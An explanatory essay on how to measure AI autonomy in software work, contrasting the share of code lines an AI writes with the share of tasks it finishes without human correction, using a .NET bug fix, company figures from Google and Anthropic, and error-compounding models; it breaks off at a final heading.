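# Measuring AI autonomy by completed work instead of lines or tokens generated

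## What can be counted when an AI does work

Measuring AI autonomy means estimating how much work an AI system completes by itself and how much people still do. Most attempts so far concern software, where programmers keep a dated record of nearly every change, including who made it and what others thought of it. AI companies often report the share of their code that an AI wrote. That share covers only the writing, and people may still plan, check and repair most of the changes. The share of whole tasks that an AI finishes without human correction is closer to what most people mean by autonomy, but it is much harder to measure. Because one share can rise without the other, anyone deciding how far to trust an AI with a job, or how closely to supervise a company that uses AI to build AI, needs to know which one a published figure measures.

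### One change, from request to release

.NET is Microsoft's platform for building and running programs, and more than seven million developers use it each month. In January 2026, one of its engineers noticed a fault in its decoder for Base64, a way of writing any data, such as an image, in ordinary characters so that it can be sent as text. The program that calls the decoder sets aside memory for the result. If the text contained blank spaces, the decoder sometimes stopped with the error "Destination is too short" even though the memory was large enough. In the engineer's example, the decoder handled a text that decodes to a single byte when given five bytes of memory, but failed when given one.

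The engineer filed an issue, an entry in the project's public list of faults and requests, with a few lines of code that reproduced the error and a sentence on the likely cause. A few minutes later a colleague, Stephen Toub, assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal someone has set, using tools to do things such as run code. The .NET team keeps its code on the GitHub website, whose record of the change, *Fix Base64{Url} incorrectly handling small destinations when inputs contain whitespace* (2026), shows most of what followed.

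A language model produces text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The main .NET codebase has about 14 million lines and 187 million tokens, or roughly 13 tokens a line. An agent generates many more tokens than end up in the code, because its plans, commands and discarded drafts are also made of tokens. In this case, the agent kept a short condition that had been missing from the code. When the decoder is about to give the error and the text may contain blanks, it now calls an existing routine that strips the blanks and checks the size again. The agent also wrote tests, small programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the correct one.

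The agent saved these edits as commits, which are bundles of related edits with a short description that programmers can undo as a whole. On 15 January it opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it enters the main codebase. A second AI tool automatically reviewed the proposal and left one comment. Human reviewers asked for more tests, and the agent added several, including one for text containing only blanks. On 16 January a maintainer, one of the people with authority over the code, merged the seven commits into the main branch, the shared copy that everyone else builds on. Users still didn't have the fix, because a merged change reaches them only when they install a release that includes it. The team releases a new version of .NET every year and servicing updates every month.

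### The scale from token to product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides software production into six layers, each made from the output of the layer below: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. MIT Sloan's summary of the work lists the merge as a separate stage, which is useful here because that is when somebody accepts the change. With tokens added at the bottom and the product in use at the top, the layers form a scale of granularity, meaning the size of the thing counted.

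| Thing counted | What it is | In the Base64 change |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A short piece of text that a model generates | About 13 for each line kept, plus plans and drafts |
| Line | One row of program text | The missing condition and its tests |
| File | A document that holds part of the program | 3 |
| Commit | A saved bundle of related edits | 7 |
| Pull request | A proposal to change the shared code | 1, opened on 15 January |
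| Merged change | A proposal that a maintainer has accepted | 1, on 16 January |
| Release | A numbered version that users install | Shared with many other changes |
| Product in use | What people do with the software | .NET as a whole |

A *fragment* is a piece of output smaller than a finished job, such as a token, a character, a line or an accepted suggestion. A *unit of work* is a job with its own purpose and its own test for completion, such as a fixed bug, a merged change or a delivered report. Commits are usually fragments, since none of the seven in the Base64 case was the whole fix. An open pull request is a proposal that a unit of work is ready, and reviewers decide whether it is.

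The number of lines or commits in a change is not a reliable measure of the work it completes. Toub describes another bug, in the part of .NET that searches text for patterns, which would have taken hours or perhaps a day to track down by hand. The agent found it and submitted a one-line fix with tests, and the review took five minutes. A cleanup of obsolete settings, by contrast, added 316 lines and removed 2,404 across 112 files, and Toub estimated that it would have taken a couple of hours by hand. The cleanup changed far more lines but may well have saved less human time. Commit counts can also mislead. An attempt to switch one internal function to a Windows encryption library ran to more than 20 commits, over several rounds of feedback, before the team closed it without merging anything.

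The *line share* is the fraction of code, in lines, characters or tokens, attributed to AI. The *unaided completion share* is the fraction of units of work that an AI finishes to the accepted standard without human intervention. An *intervention* is any human act between the request and acceptance that changes the result, such as a redirection, an edit or a repair. For example, Toub intervened in the cleanup by telling the agent to search the whole codebase after it had missed a good number of places.

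According to Microsoft, the agent wrote the fix, the first tests and the additional tests for the Base64 change, so the agent's line share is at or near 100%. But the change adds nothing to the unaided completion share, because the reviewers' requests changed the result.

### Three choices behind "completed"

That verdict depends on one definition of "finishes", and other definitions are reasonable. Anyone who counts completed work has to choose who judges it, what standard they apply, and how much human help to allow.

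The maintainers considered the Base64 change finished when they merged it. The engineer who had reported the fault later realised that it had other variations, reopened the issue and submitted another pull request. The agent's fix was correct, and the second pull request left it unchanged, but the fix covered only the cases in the report. The work therefore counts as a success if we count merged pull requests, but not if we count issues that stay closed. We could also judge completion with automated tests, which are cheap and consistent but check only what somebody thought to write down. An outside expert or a paying customer might catch more, but their judgments would cost more and vary more from one judge to another.

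Microsoft's tallies use the merge as the standard of success, which can miss useful work. In one case, the agent worked on an issue proposing that .NET reject an odd but permitted kind of search pattern. It made the change cleanly but had to rewrite existing tests to do so. When Toub read the rewritten tests, he saw that the old behaviour was a deliberate design decision. He closed both the pull request and the issue, and estimated that the exercise had saved several hours of investigation. The merge standard counts this as a failure, though it looks more like a completed investigation attached to a code change that nobody should have wanted. Whether it counts as completed work depends on whether one takes the request to have been for the investigation or the code change.

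Human help is the hardest of the three choices because people can help at several points. One is the brief. The Base64 issue pointed to the faulty logic, and for a different bug Toub's request included a hypothesis about the cause and a rough outline of the fix. In the one-line case, the agent located the cause itself. None of this help counts as an intervention, because it came before the agent started, but it left the agent much less to do in some cases than in others. People can also help before anyone writes a brief. When the .NET team first used the agent, in May 2025, it had written no build instructions, and a firewall blocked downloads that the build needed. The agent could not compile or test its code until people fixed both problems. A completion count therefore means little without some description of the help people gave in advance.

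Only some of a user's answers to an agent's questions count as interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops and turns to its user. Sometimes it offers a choice between approaches, and the user's answer is an intervention because it changes the solution. Sometimes it lacks a password or an access right, and supplying the password is not an intervention because the agent still decides the solution.

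Review needs a similar distinction, based on whether it alters the result. A comment that leads to new tests does, but reading a change and approving it does not, however long the reading took. Microsoft uses a narrower rule and counts as "human intervention" only the commits that a person pushes directly to the agent's branch (its working copy of the code), so comments that the agent then acts on do not count. The advantage is that a program can extract such commits from the records without anyone interpreting a conversation. But the rule misses cases where a reviewer changes the whole direction of the work without writing any code. The wider definition, which also counts comments that alter the result, seems better for judging how much people delegate.

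The last kind of help is repair, where a person rewrites part of the output. A count that allows unlimited repair measures very little, because any output that somebody is willing to fix then counts as work the AI completed.

### What an AI could finish and what people let it finish

Autonomy can mean what an AI could finish alone (*capability*) or what people let it finish alone (*practice*), and the two are easy to confuse.

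Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grade it in five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with an example in which the model, its tools and the request stay the same. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code. At the third level, the agent plans and does the research, and consults the user about which literature to explore further. By their definition, a very capable agent that must ask before every action has much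 less autonomy than a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anthropic describes such tests as idealised, with no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in daily use the agent pauses for feedback and users interrupt it. The company uses the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise in practice. People can also give an agent work that it does not do reliably, which is probably more worrying for safety.

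In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for the automation of AI research. They treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of what AI could take over. They propose measuring the extent of automation in practice with other evidence, such as staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time.

The share of tasks an AI completes unaided can describe either kind of autonomy, depending on where the tasks come from. In a test, the AI gets every task in the set, but at work people choose which tasks to give it. The .NET maintainers tend to give the agent bounded tasks and keep those that need more judgment, so the share it completes could rise because the agent improved or because the maintainers became choosier. To tell which happened, one also has to know what fraction of all the work they hand over.

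### From autocomplete to agents

Many of the measures in use date from when this problem hardly arose, because the AI did not finish anything. GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022, began as autocomplete. It suggested the next bit of code while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. The natural measure was the acceptance rate, which GitHub defines as the percentage of suggestions that users accept. From early 2025, developers could instead describe a task to an agent that edits several files and runs the code while they watch. The agent that later fixed the Base64 bug, which GitHub introduced in May 2025, works on a remote machine and returns a pull request. Demirer and colleagues call the first kind of agent synchronous and the second asynchronous. In their scheme, autocomplete helps only with lines, synchronous agents produce lines and files and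 assist with commits and pull requests, and asynchronous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request.

Acceptance rate records programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggested code, and agents have largely removed that step. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, so GitHub counts their edits in separate totals of lines added and deleted. In the page's sample data, agent edits add 2,342 lines and delete 947, with no lines suggested and no acceptances, so an acceptance rate in lines would be zero divided by zero. Even for autocomplete, the measure was weak because programmers delete and rewrite much of what they accept. Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Copilot while making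 a 10-line pull request.

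## Counting the lines and characters an AI wrote

A line share, unlike an acceptance rate, is a percentage of the code itself. To calculate it, someone has to decide which code to credit to AI, how to count that code if a person later edits it, and which code to include in the total. Companies and researchers have made these decisions so differently that two figures for the same organisation can differ by tens of percentage points, even when both are reported honestly.

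### Deciding who wrote a line

The most exact records come from code editors. Google's internal tools log what its engineers type, paste and accept from AI. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) divides the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand, leaving out pasted characters. By June 2024 the result was 50%, although engineers accepted only 37% of the suggestions that stayed on their screens for more than 750 milliseconds. This method doesn't require guessing who wrote the code, but it misses agents that work outside the editor.

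Labels on commits fill part of that gap. A commit records the account that saved it, and some coding agents have their own account or list themselves as co-author in the description, so an organisation can add up the lines in the labelled commits. This works well for a change like the Base64 fix, where the agent wrote all the code and saved it. The count misses code that a programmer copies from a chat window and commits under their own name. It can also credit an agent with a whole commit when a person rewrote half of it before saving.

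Researchers outside a company often have neither logs nor reliable labels, so they infer authorship from the code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell human-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from AI-written ones. Their human examples were mostly from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, with some later ones because programming styles change. To get AI examples that did the same jobs, they asked one language model to describe each human function in English and a second model to write a function from the description.

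The classifier scored a ROC AUC of 0.964 on functions held out from training. This means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. That is a good score, but each function in the test had a single known author. In real commits, a person has often edited what the AI wrote, and the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles that mixed code.

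The remaining method is to ask developers. DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, surveys developers at more than 400 companies. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites". DX warns that developers may underreport where agents run entirely on their own, and overreport where they think using AI makes them look good. It treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers delegate, because it assumes they are thinking of how often they use AI and not how many lines it writes. If that assumption is right, the survey comes closest of the four methods to measuring delegation, although it is the least exact.

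### Later edits and the choice of total

The methods also differ in how they treat code that people change afterwards. Google's 2024 formula counts a character as AI-written when the engineer accepts it and does not adjust for later deletions. DX lets each respondent decide which rewrites are "major". A count of merged lines excludes lines that people deleted before the merge, but it still needs a rule for lines that an AI drafted and a person corrected.

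The choice of total often matters more. Suppose a programmer accepts 60 lines of AI suggestions, types 40 lines and pastes 50 from an older file. The programmer then deletes 20 of the AI's lines before the merge. The same afternoon, an agent writes a 200-line script to check some data, which the programmer runs once and throws away.

| Rule | AI lines | All lines | Line share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and typed lines in the editor | 60 | 100 | 60% |
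| Lines in the merged change | 40 | 130 | 31% |
| Merged lines plus the throwaway script | 240 | 330 | 73% |

Each of these rules is an honest measure of something different. The editor rule measures how the programmer entered code, the merge rule measures what went into the shared codebase, and the widest rule measures everything that was of some use. The AI share also depends on whether the total includes files that non-AI programs generate automatically. Many codebases contain such files, and counting them lowers the AI share even though no person wrote them.

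### The published figures

Google has the longest public series of figures. On its October 2024 earnings call, chief executive Pichai (2024) said AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That was half the share that Chandra and Tabachnyk had published four months earlier. Google's engineers probably hadn't cut back on AI in those months. A wider total that included pasted or automatically generated code would explain the drop, but Pichai didn't say how the share was calculated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives later figures of 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

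Google's three numbers span a change in how people work with the AI, so they don't all measure the same activity. In 2024 that activity was mostly autocomplete, and by April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who supervise autonomous digital teams.

Anthropic defines Claude's share of code more precisely, as the fraction of lines merged to production (the code that runs the company's real systems) that it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) reported as the company prepared to go public, puts this share at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. The company calls the figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also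 covered scripts and experimental code.

The same article also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its introduction instead compares the eightfold figure with 2021–2025, a higher baseline because output had begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic updated both numbers in a securities filing in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The jump from eightfold to 45-fold in one quarter is so steep that the two multiples may not measure the same thing.

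Figures that cover many organisations are lower. In DX's survey, the AI-authored share of code was 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% in preliminary results for the second. The median was around 50% for companies of every size. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do, run by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. On average, respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That includes code people wrote with AI's help, so the result isn't comparable with DX's.

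In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US contributors published on GitHub in December 2024. The estimate is based on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers, and an earlier version of the paper put it at 30.1%. Both figures predate the spread of coding agents and cover only Python code in open-source projects. The researchers note that their estimate resembles what Microsoft and Google have claimed for their own code. This is weaker support than it seems, because Google's own two figures for 2024 were about 25% and 50%.

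| Date | Code counted | AI share | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Characters accepted or typed in Google's editors | 50% | Editor logs | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | New code at Google | Over 25% | Company's count | Pichai |
| Around the end of 2024 | US open-source Python functions | 29% | Classifier | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| 2025 | Code that Sonar's respondents contributed | 42% | Survey, including assisted code | EconoTimes |
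| Autumn 2025 | New code at Google | 50% | Company's count | Semafor |
| January–March 2026 | Code at companies in DX's survey | 27.4% | Survey | DX |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% | Company's count | Semafor |
| April–June 2026 | Code at more than 400 companies | 51.9% | Survey | DX |
| May 2026 | Lines merged to production at Anthropic | Over 80% | Company's attribution records | Anthropic |
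| September 2026 | Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% | Company's count | Anthropic's securities filing |

### The forecast of 90%

Most of a public argument about one forecast came down to which code was counted in the total. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would probably be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code the forecast covered.

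About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". News articles repeated his first statement without this qualification.

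Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, checked the claim that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Greenblatt read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone, and reached a different number for each way of counting:

- On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90% of merged lines.
- Across the whole company, AI wrote much less than 90% of merged lines, "more like 50%".
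- With all code that was of any use, including scripts that people ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Greenblatt chose merged code as the fairest test because most people mean merged code when they ask how much code an engineer wrote. The test excluded code that AI systems produce as part of their own training. It included work that employees would not have got round to without AI, such as web pages for viewing experimental results, as long as a person might have done it. By this test the forecast had failed, and Greenblatt instead expected AI to reach the 90% mark nine to fifteen months after March 2025. These numbers rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders cannot check. Greenblatt mainly asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and state exactly what it included.

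*When AI builds itself* partly met that request eight months later. It says, as Greenblatt had, that "90% or more" is higher than "over 80%" because it includes scripts and experiments. It also helps to date the outcome. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic could say only that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines, and the first official figure above 90% is for September 2026, eighteen months after the forecast. Judged by merged code, Amodei was probably about a year too early, and Greenblatt's revised range was somewhat early too. The forecast does worse for programmers in general, since DX's respondents put the share at about half in the second quarter of 2026. Even so, anyone who dismissed the forecast in 2025 as a wild exaggeration was further off than Amodei, because Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from low single digits to over 90% in about a year and a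 half.

### What the line share is good for

That history is also the best argument for the metric. Once the logging is in place, a company can easily recalculate the share of lines written by AI every week, without asking anyone to judge the quality of the work. Greenblatt thinks this share is a poor measure of automation but still considers merged lines worth tracking, because they have some predictive value and are easier to measure than the speed-up that engineers get from AI.

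It shows adoption particularly well. Daniotti and colleagues found that the AI share of US Python functions jumped soon after GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. For the end of 2024, their first estimates for six countries ranged from 30.1% in the United States to 11.7% in China. Among US developers, the share in 2024 ranged from 41% for people new to GitHub to 28% for the most experienced. They did not have to ask anyone how much AI they used, and the same classifier scored every function, so the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. (China's figure is an exception, since many programmers there use a different website.)

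If AI wrote only 3% of a company's merged lines, it is very unlikely to have finished most of the company's software work, even allowing for the occasional one-line fix that saves a day. But a high share of lines doesn't show that AI finished most of the work.

Comparisons over time are reliable only if the counting rule and the way of working both stay the same. The near-doubling DX reported in a single quarter may reflect a real surge in the use of agents, and DX attributes it to newer models, better tools and company mandates. Developers may also have changed what they count as AI-written code.

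### Blurred authorship and easy inflation

Measuring the share of lines an AI wrote requires each line to have one author. That was roughly true of autocomplete, where a log could separate accepted characters from typed ones. It is less true when an engineer explains the cause of a bug, outlines the fix and has an agent write it out, or when an agent writes a draft that the engineer then reworks line by line. Any rule for splitting the credit in such cases is arbitrary. Sonar's phrase "significantly assisted" avoids the need for one by counting all such code, but the resulting number could describe almost any degree of help.

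AI can also raise its share of lines by writing longer code. DX found that the median pull request at the companies it studied grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, and it attributes the growth to AI's tendency to write more lines than people do. Suppose an AI needs 72 lines for a job that a person would do in 44. If each does half the jobs, the AI's share of lines is 72 out of 116, or 62%, which is 12 percentage points higher than its share of the jobs. Greenblatt also notes that because AI code is so easy to produce, people use it for things that were barely worth writing, and those lines count as much as any others.

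People also have reasons to push the number up. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, and Semafor mentions that Meta has a target close to Google's 75%. An engineer who wants to meet such a target can ask an agent for a change that would have been quicker to type. Greenblatt suspected a milder form of this at Anthropic, where employees may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to use it and to test the company's product. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. But companies that sell AI coding tools also gain when the published share rises, and several of the figures above come from an earnings call, interviews and a securities filing.

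The volume figures need the same caution. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code volume almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The gap between code volume and finished work is also a separate question from who wrote the code.

### When the share nears 100%

Even an accurate line share becomes less informative as it rises. If AI writes *r* lines for each line a person writes, its line share is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). At Google's 25%, AI wrote one line for every three by people. At 50% it wrote one for one, and at 75% three for one. The ratio tripled each time while the share rose by 25 points. If the ratio tripled again, the share would reach 90%, and the next two triplings would take it to about 96% and 99%. The share would therefore appear to level off even if the ratio kept growing at the same rate.

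Once an AI writes nearly all of the code, errors in attribution can be larger than the differences anyone wants to see. Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines, and if those lines made up 3% of all code, a true share of 98% would be recorded as 95%.

Taken together, the two latest Anthropic figures show that "over 90%" doesn't mean people still write up to a tenth of the code by hand. If an engineer now contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 90% of it, the other tenth is 4.5 times the engineer's entire 2024 contribution. Engineers who mostly direct and review are surely not typing over four times as much as they used to. Either Claude's true share is far above 90% (it would have to be about 98% for the remainder to match the 2024 volume), or much of the remainder is automatically generated code and lines that the attribution missed. The two figures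 cover slightly different periods, but that cannot account for a gap this large.

Above all, a line share near 100% does not show how much an engineer delegates. An engineer who dictates each step to an agent and sends back every draft can have the same 100% share as one who describes a goal in the morning and merges the result in the evening.

Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that in October 2026 Pichai said the percentage of AI-written code had lost its relevance at Google, and that the company now tracks productivity and quality. One measure of quality is the rate of rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change that has already gone in. It fell by about a third in the four weeks after Google gave its developers a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to a podcast interview summarised by 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. Unlike the percentage of AI-written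 code, the rollback rate depends on whether the code worked, but it doesn't measure how much people helped. They can help a great deal even where AI writes nearly all the code. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

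## Why a high share of lines can go with little finished work

An AI can write nearly every line of a team's code while people correct nearly every change, because a correction may touch only a few lines out of hundreds. The opposite can also happen, with an AI that writes very little code finishing most of a team's changes. Two formulas show why. Let *F* be the line share:

*F* = lines written by AI ÷ all lines

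Let *U* be the unaided completion share. Each unit of work gets a weight *w* for how much it counts, and a mark *c*, which is 1 if the AI finished the unit to the accepted standard with no intervention and 0 if it didn't. Then:

*U* = sum of (*w* × *c*) ÷ sum of *w*

If all units have the same weight, *U* is the fraction of units that the AI finished alone. Each unit's mark is 1 if the AI finished it alone and 0 otherwise. If a person rewrites one line of a 1,000-line change, the AI's share of its lines drops only from 100% to 99.9%, but the change's mark drops from 1 to 0.

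### Two teams with ten changes each

Suppose two teams each merge ten changes totaling 10,000 lines. Team A's AI drafts ten changes of 1,000 lines each. One needs no help, and people fix the other nine by rewriting about 111 lines in each. Team B's AI finishes six 50-line changes alone, and people write the other four, which total 9,700 lines.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written by AI | 9,000 | 300 |
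| Lines written by people | 1,000 | 9,700 |
| Changes the AI finished alone | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Line share, *F* | 90% | 3% |
| Unaided completion share, *U* | 10% | 60% |

Neither share puts a useful limit on the other. *F* can be 100% while *U* is zero, if reviewers request corrections to every change and the AI types them all, as it did for the Base64 fix. *U* can approach 100% while *F* stays near zero, if the AI finishes hundreds of small fixes and people write one enormous change. Only when *U* is exactly 100% must *F* also be 100%, because then the AI has written everything.

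Real figures can resemble team A's. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but 88% of code changes still needed a person, leaving only about 12% that didn't. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code when the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

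The gap isn't always so wide. For May 2026, Anthropic published a line share of over 80% and a 76% success rate for Claude Code on its employees' most open-ended tasks. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without corrections. The 76% is only a rough stand-in for *U*, because a session isn't a merged change and another Claude model judged the success.

### What each change should count for

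The AI wrote six of Team B's ten changes, but those six were small and the four that people wrote were large. The 60% may seem too generous because it weights every change equally, so a corrected typo counts as much as a new payment system.

Weighting changes by length is easy but has the same faults as the line share. With lines as weights, team B's *U* falls to 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%. *U* can then never exceed *F*, because the AI wrote every line of every change it finished alone. The line share is therefore a ceiling on unaided work only if changes are valued in proportion to their length.

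Weighting changes by the hours a skilled person would need without AI is better, but it can raise or lower the AI's share of the work. Suppose team B's six small changes would each take an hour by hand and its four large ones 20 hours each. The AI then finished 6 of 86 hours of work, or 7%. If instead the small changes fixed obscure bugs that would each take a person eight hours to track down, and the large ones were mechanical cleanups of two hours each, the AI finished 48 of 56 hours, or 86%. The .NET team's one-line fix and 112-file cleanup are real examples of such a fix and such a cleanup.

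Hours are also an imperfect weight, because somebody has to estimate them for work that no person did. They measure effort, and a change can take a long time to make by hand without being worth much. Hours still seem the best of the three weights for judging delegation, provided that whoever publishes the figure also gives the unweighted count.

### How small corrections add up

Team A's people rewrote a tenth of the code, but on long jobs, much rarer corrections are enough to lower *U*. Suppose a job takes *n* steps and each step independently needs a human correction with probability *q*. The probability that no step needs correction is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, then 99% of the AI's steps need no correction, but only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of its 100-step jobs need none.

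If each step produces the same amount of code and a correction replaces that step's code, then *F* is 1 − *q* and *U* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| Line share | *U* for 10-step jobs | *U* for 100-step jobs | *U* for 1,000-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small differences in line share between rows go with large differences in *U*. If a company's line share rose from 99% to 99.9%, it would go from correcting most of its 100-step jobs to correcting one in ten.

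*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a job can have before the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln *s* ÷ ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the error rate per step. For a 50% chance, that gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of job an AI can finish. The derivation assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself, but both assumptions are often wrong.

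### When errors cluster

The same rate of correction can go with almost any completion share, *U*. If people correct 100 of the 10,000 steps in 100 jobs of 100 steps each, the line share is 99% however the corrections are distributed. But *U* is zero if every job has one correction, and 99% if all the corrections fall in the same job. If corrections fall independently, *U* is about 37%.

Corrections cluster partly because some jobs are harder than others. If half the jobs never need a correction and the rest need one at 2% of steps, the average is still 1%, but the AI finishes 57% of the 100-step jobs alone. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) raised this complication for the proposal that agents fail at a constant rate. Ord gave up that proposal in February 2026.

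In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence formula on 19 models. They built simulated web services and gave the models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired password token and then fetching a reading with it. They also ran each subtask separately. Multiplying the separate success rates gave a predicted completion rate of 41% for the 20-subtask chains. The actual rate was 74%, excluding two services where no model passed the longest chain.

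Wan and colleagues think that a model that handles the early parts of a service tends to handle the later ones too. But they also graded the chains more leniently, checking only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. They didn't separate the two effects, so the 33-point gap probably overstates the real clustering.

A job can also fail when almost everything in it is right. In 77% of the failed runs on those longest chains, the model left the service in the correct state but got the final answer wrong, for example by omitting a field. These runs would have scored very high on a count of correct steps. Nearly all of them came from two of the nine services, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere.

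Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

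This kind of dependence makes a spoiled job worse but doesn't affect a job with no mistakes so far. Putting the average error rate into (1 − *q*)ⁿ therefore underestimates the share of jobs completed, because the average includes later errors in jobs that had already gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the record grew longer, even when everything in it was correct, so using an error rate measured on short jobs would overestimate the share of long jobs completed.

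*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of the formula. It takes each step's chance of failure, given that no earlier step has failed, subtracts each chance from one and multiplies the results. This holds whether or not the steps are independent, but it requires a separate rate for every step, which few organisations could supply.

### When agents repair their own mistakes

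The compounding formula uses the rate of human corrections, so it excludes mistakes that the agent fixes before a person sees the work, even if the agent's log contains many of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten before handing over the work. The rate in the formula is then 0.1%, and *U* for 100-step jobs is 90% instead of 37%.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model in which work is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating clean work and a 5% chance of pushing contaminated work beyond repair. If the agent never repairs anything, the work has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of being clean after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing contaminated work at each step, that chance rises to about 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that the ability to recover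 can matter as much as the error rate.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a language model solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. The system sampled at least three answers for every move, chose between them by vote, and finished without a mistake. Without voting, the model would have needed an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves or lower to have even a 50% chance of doing the same. The method suits work that divides into small steps with a clear right answer, which most software jobs don't.

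In ordinary work, agents are better at repairing mistakes that produce an error message than mistakes that don't. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world and found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but tended to lose details over long runs when nothing prompted them. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure in 72% of them. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents catch mistakes in successful ones, but it suggests why a person reading the result may find an error that the agent could have noticed.

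For these reasons, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is a baseline to compare measurements with, but a poor substitute for counting finished jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also treats it as a baseline. In the alternative it describes, long runs either go fine or go badly wrong, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

### From more code to more useful work

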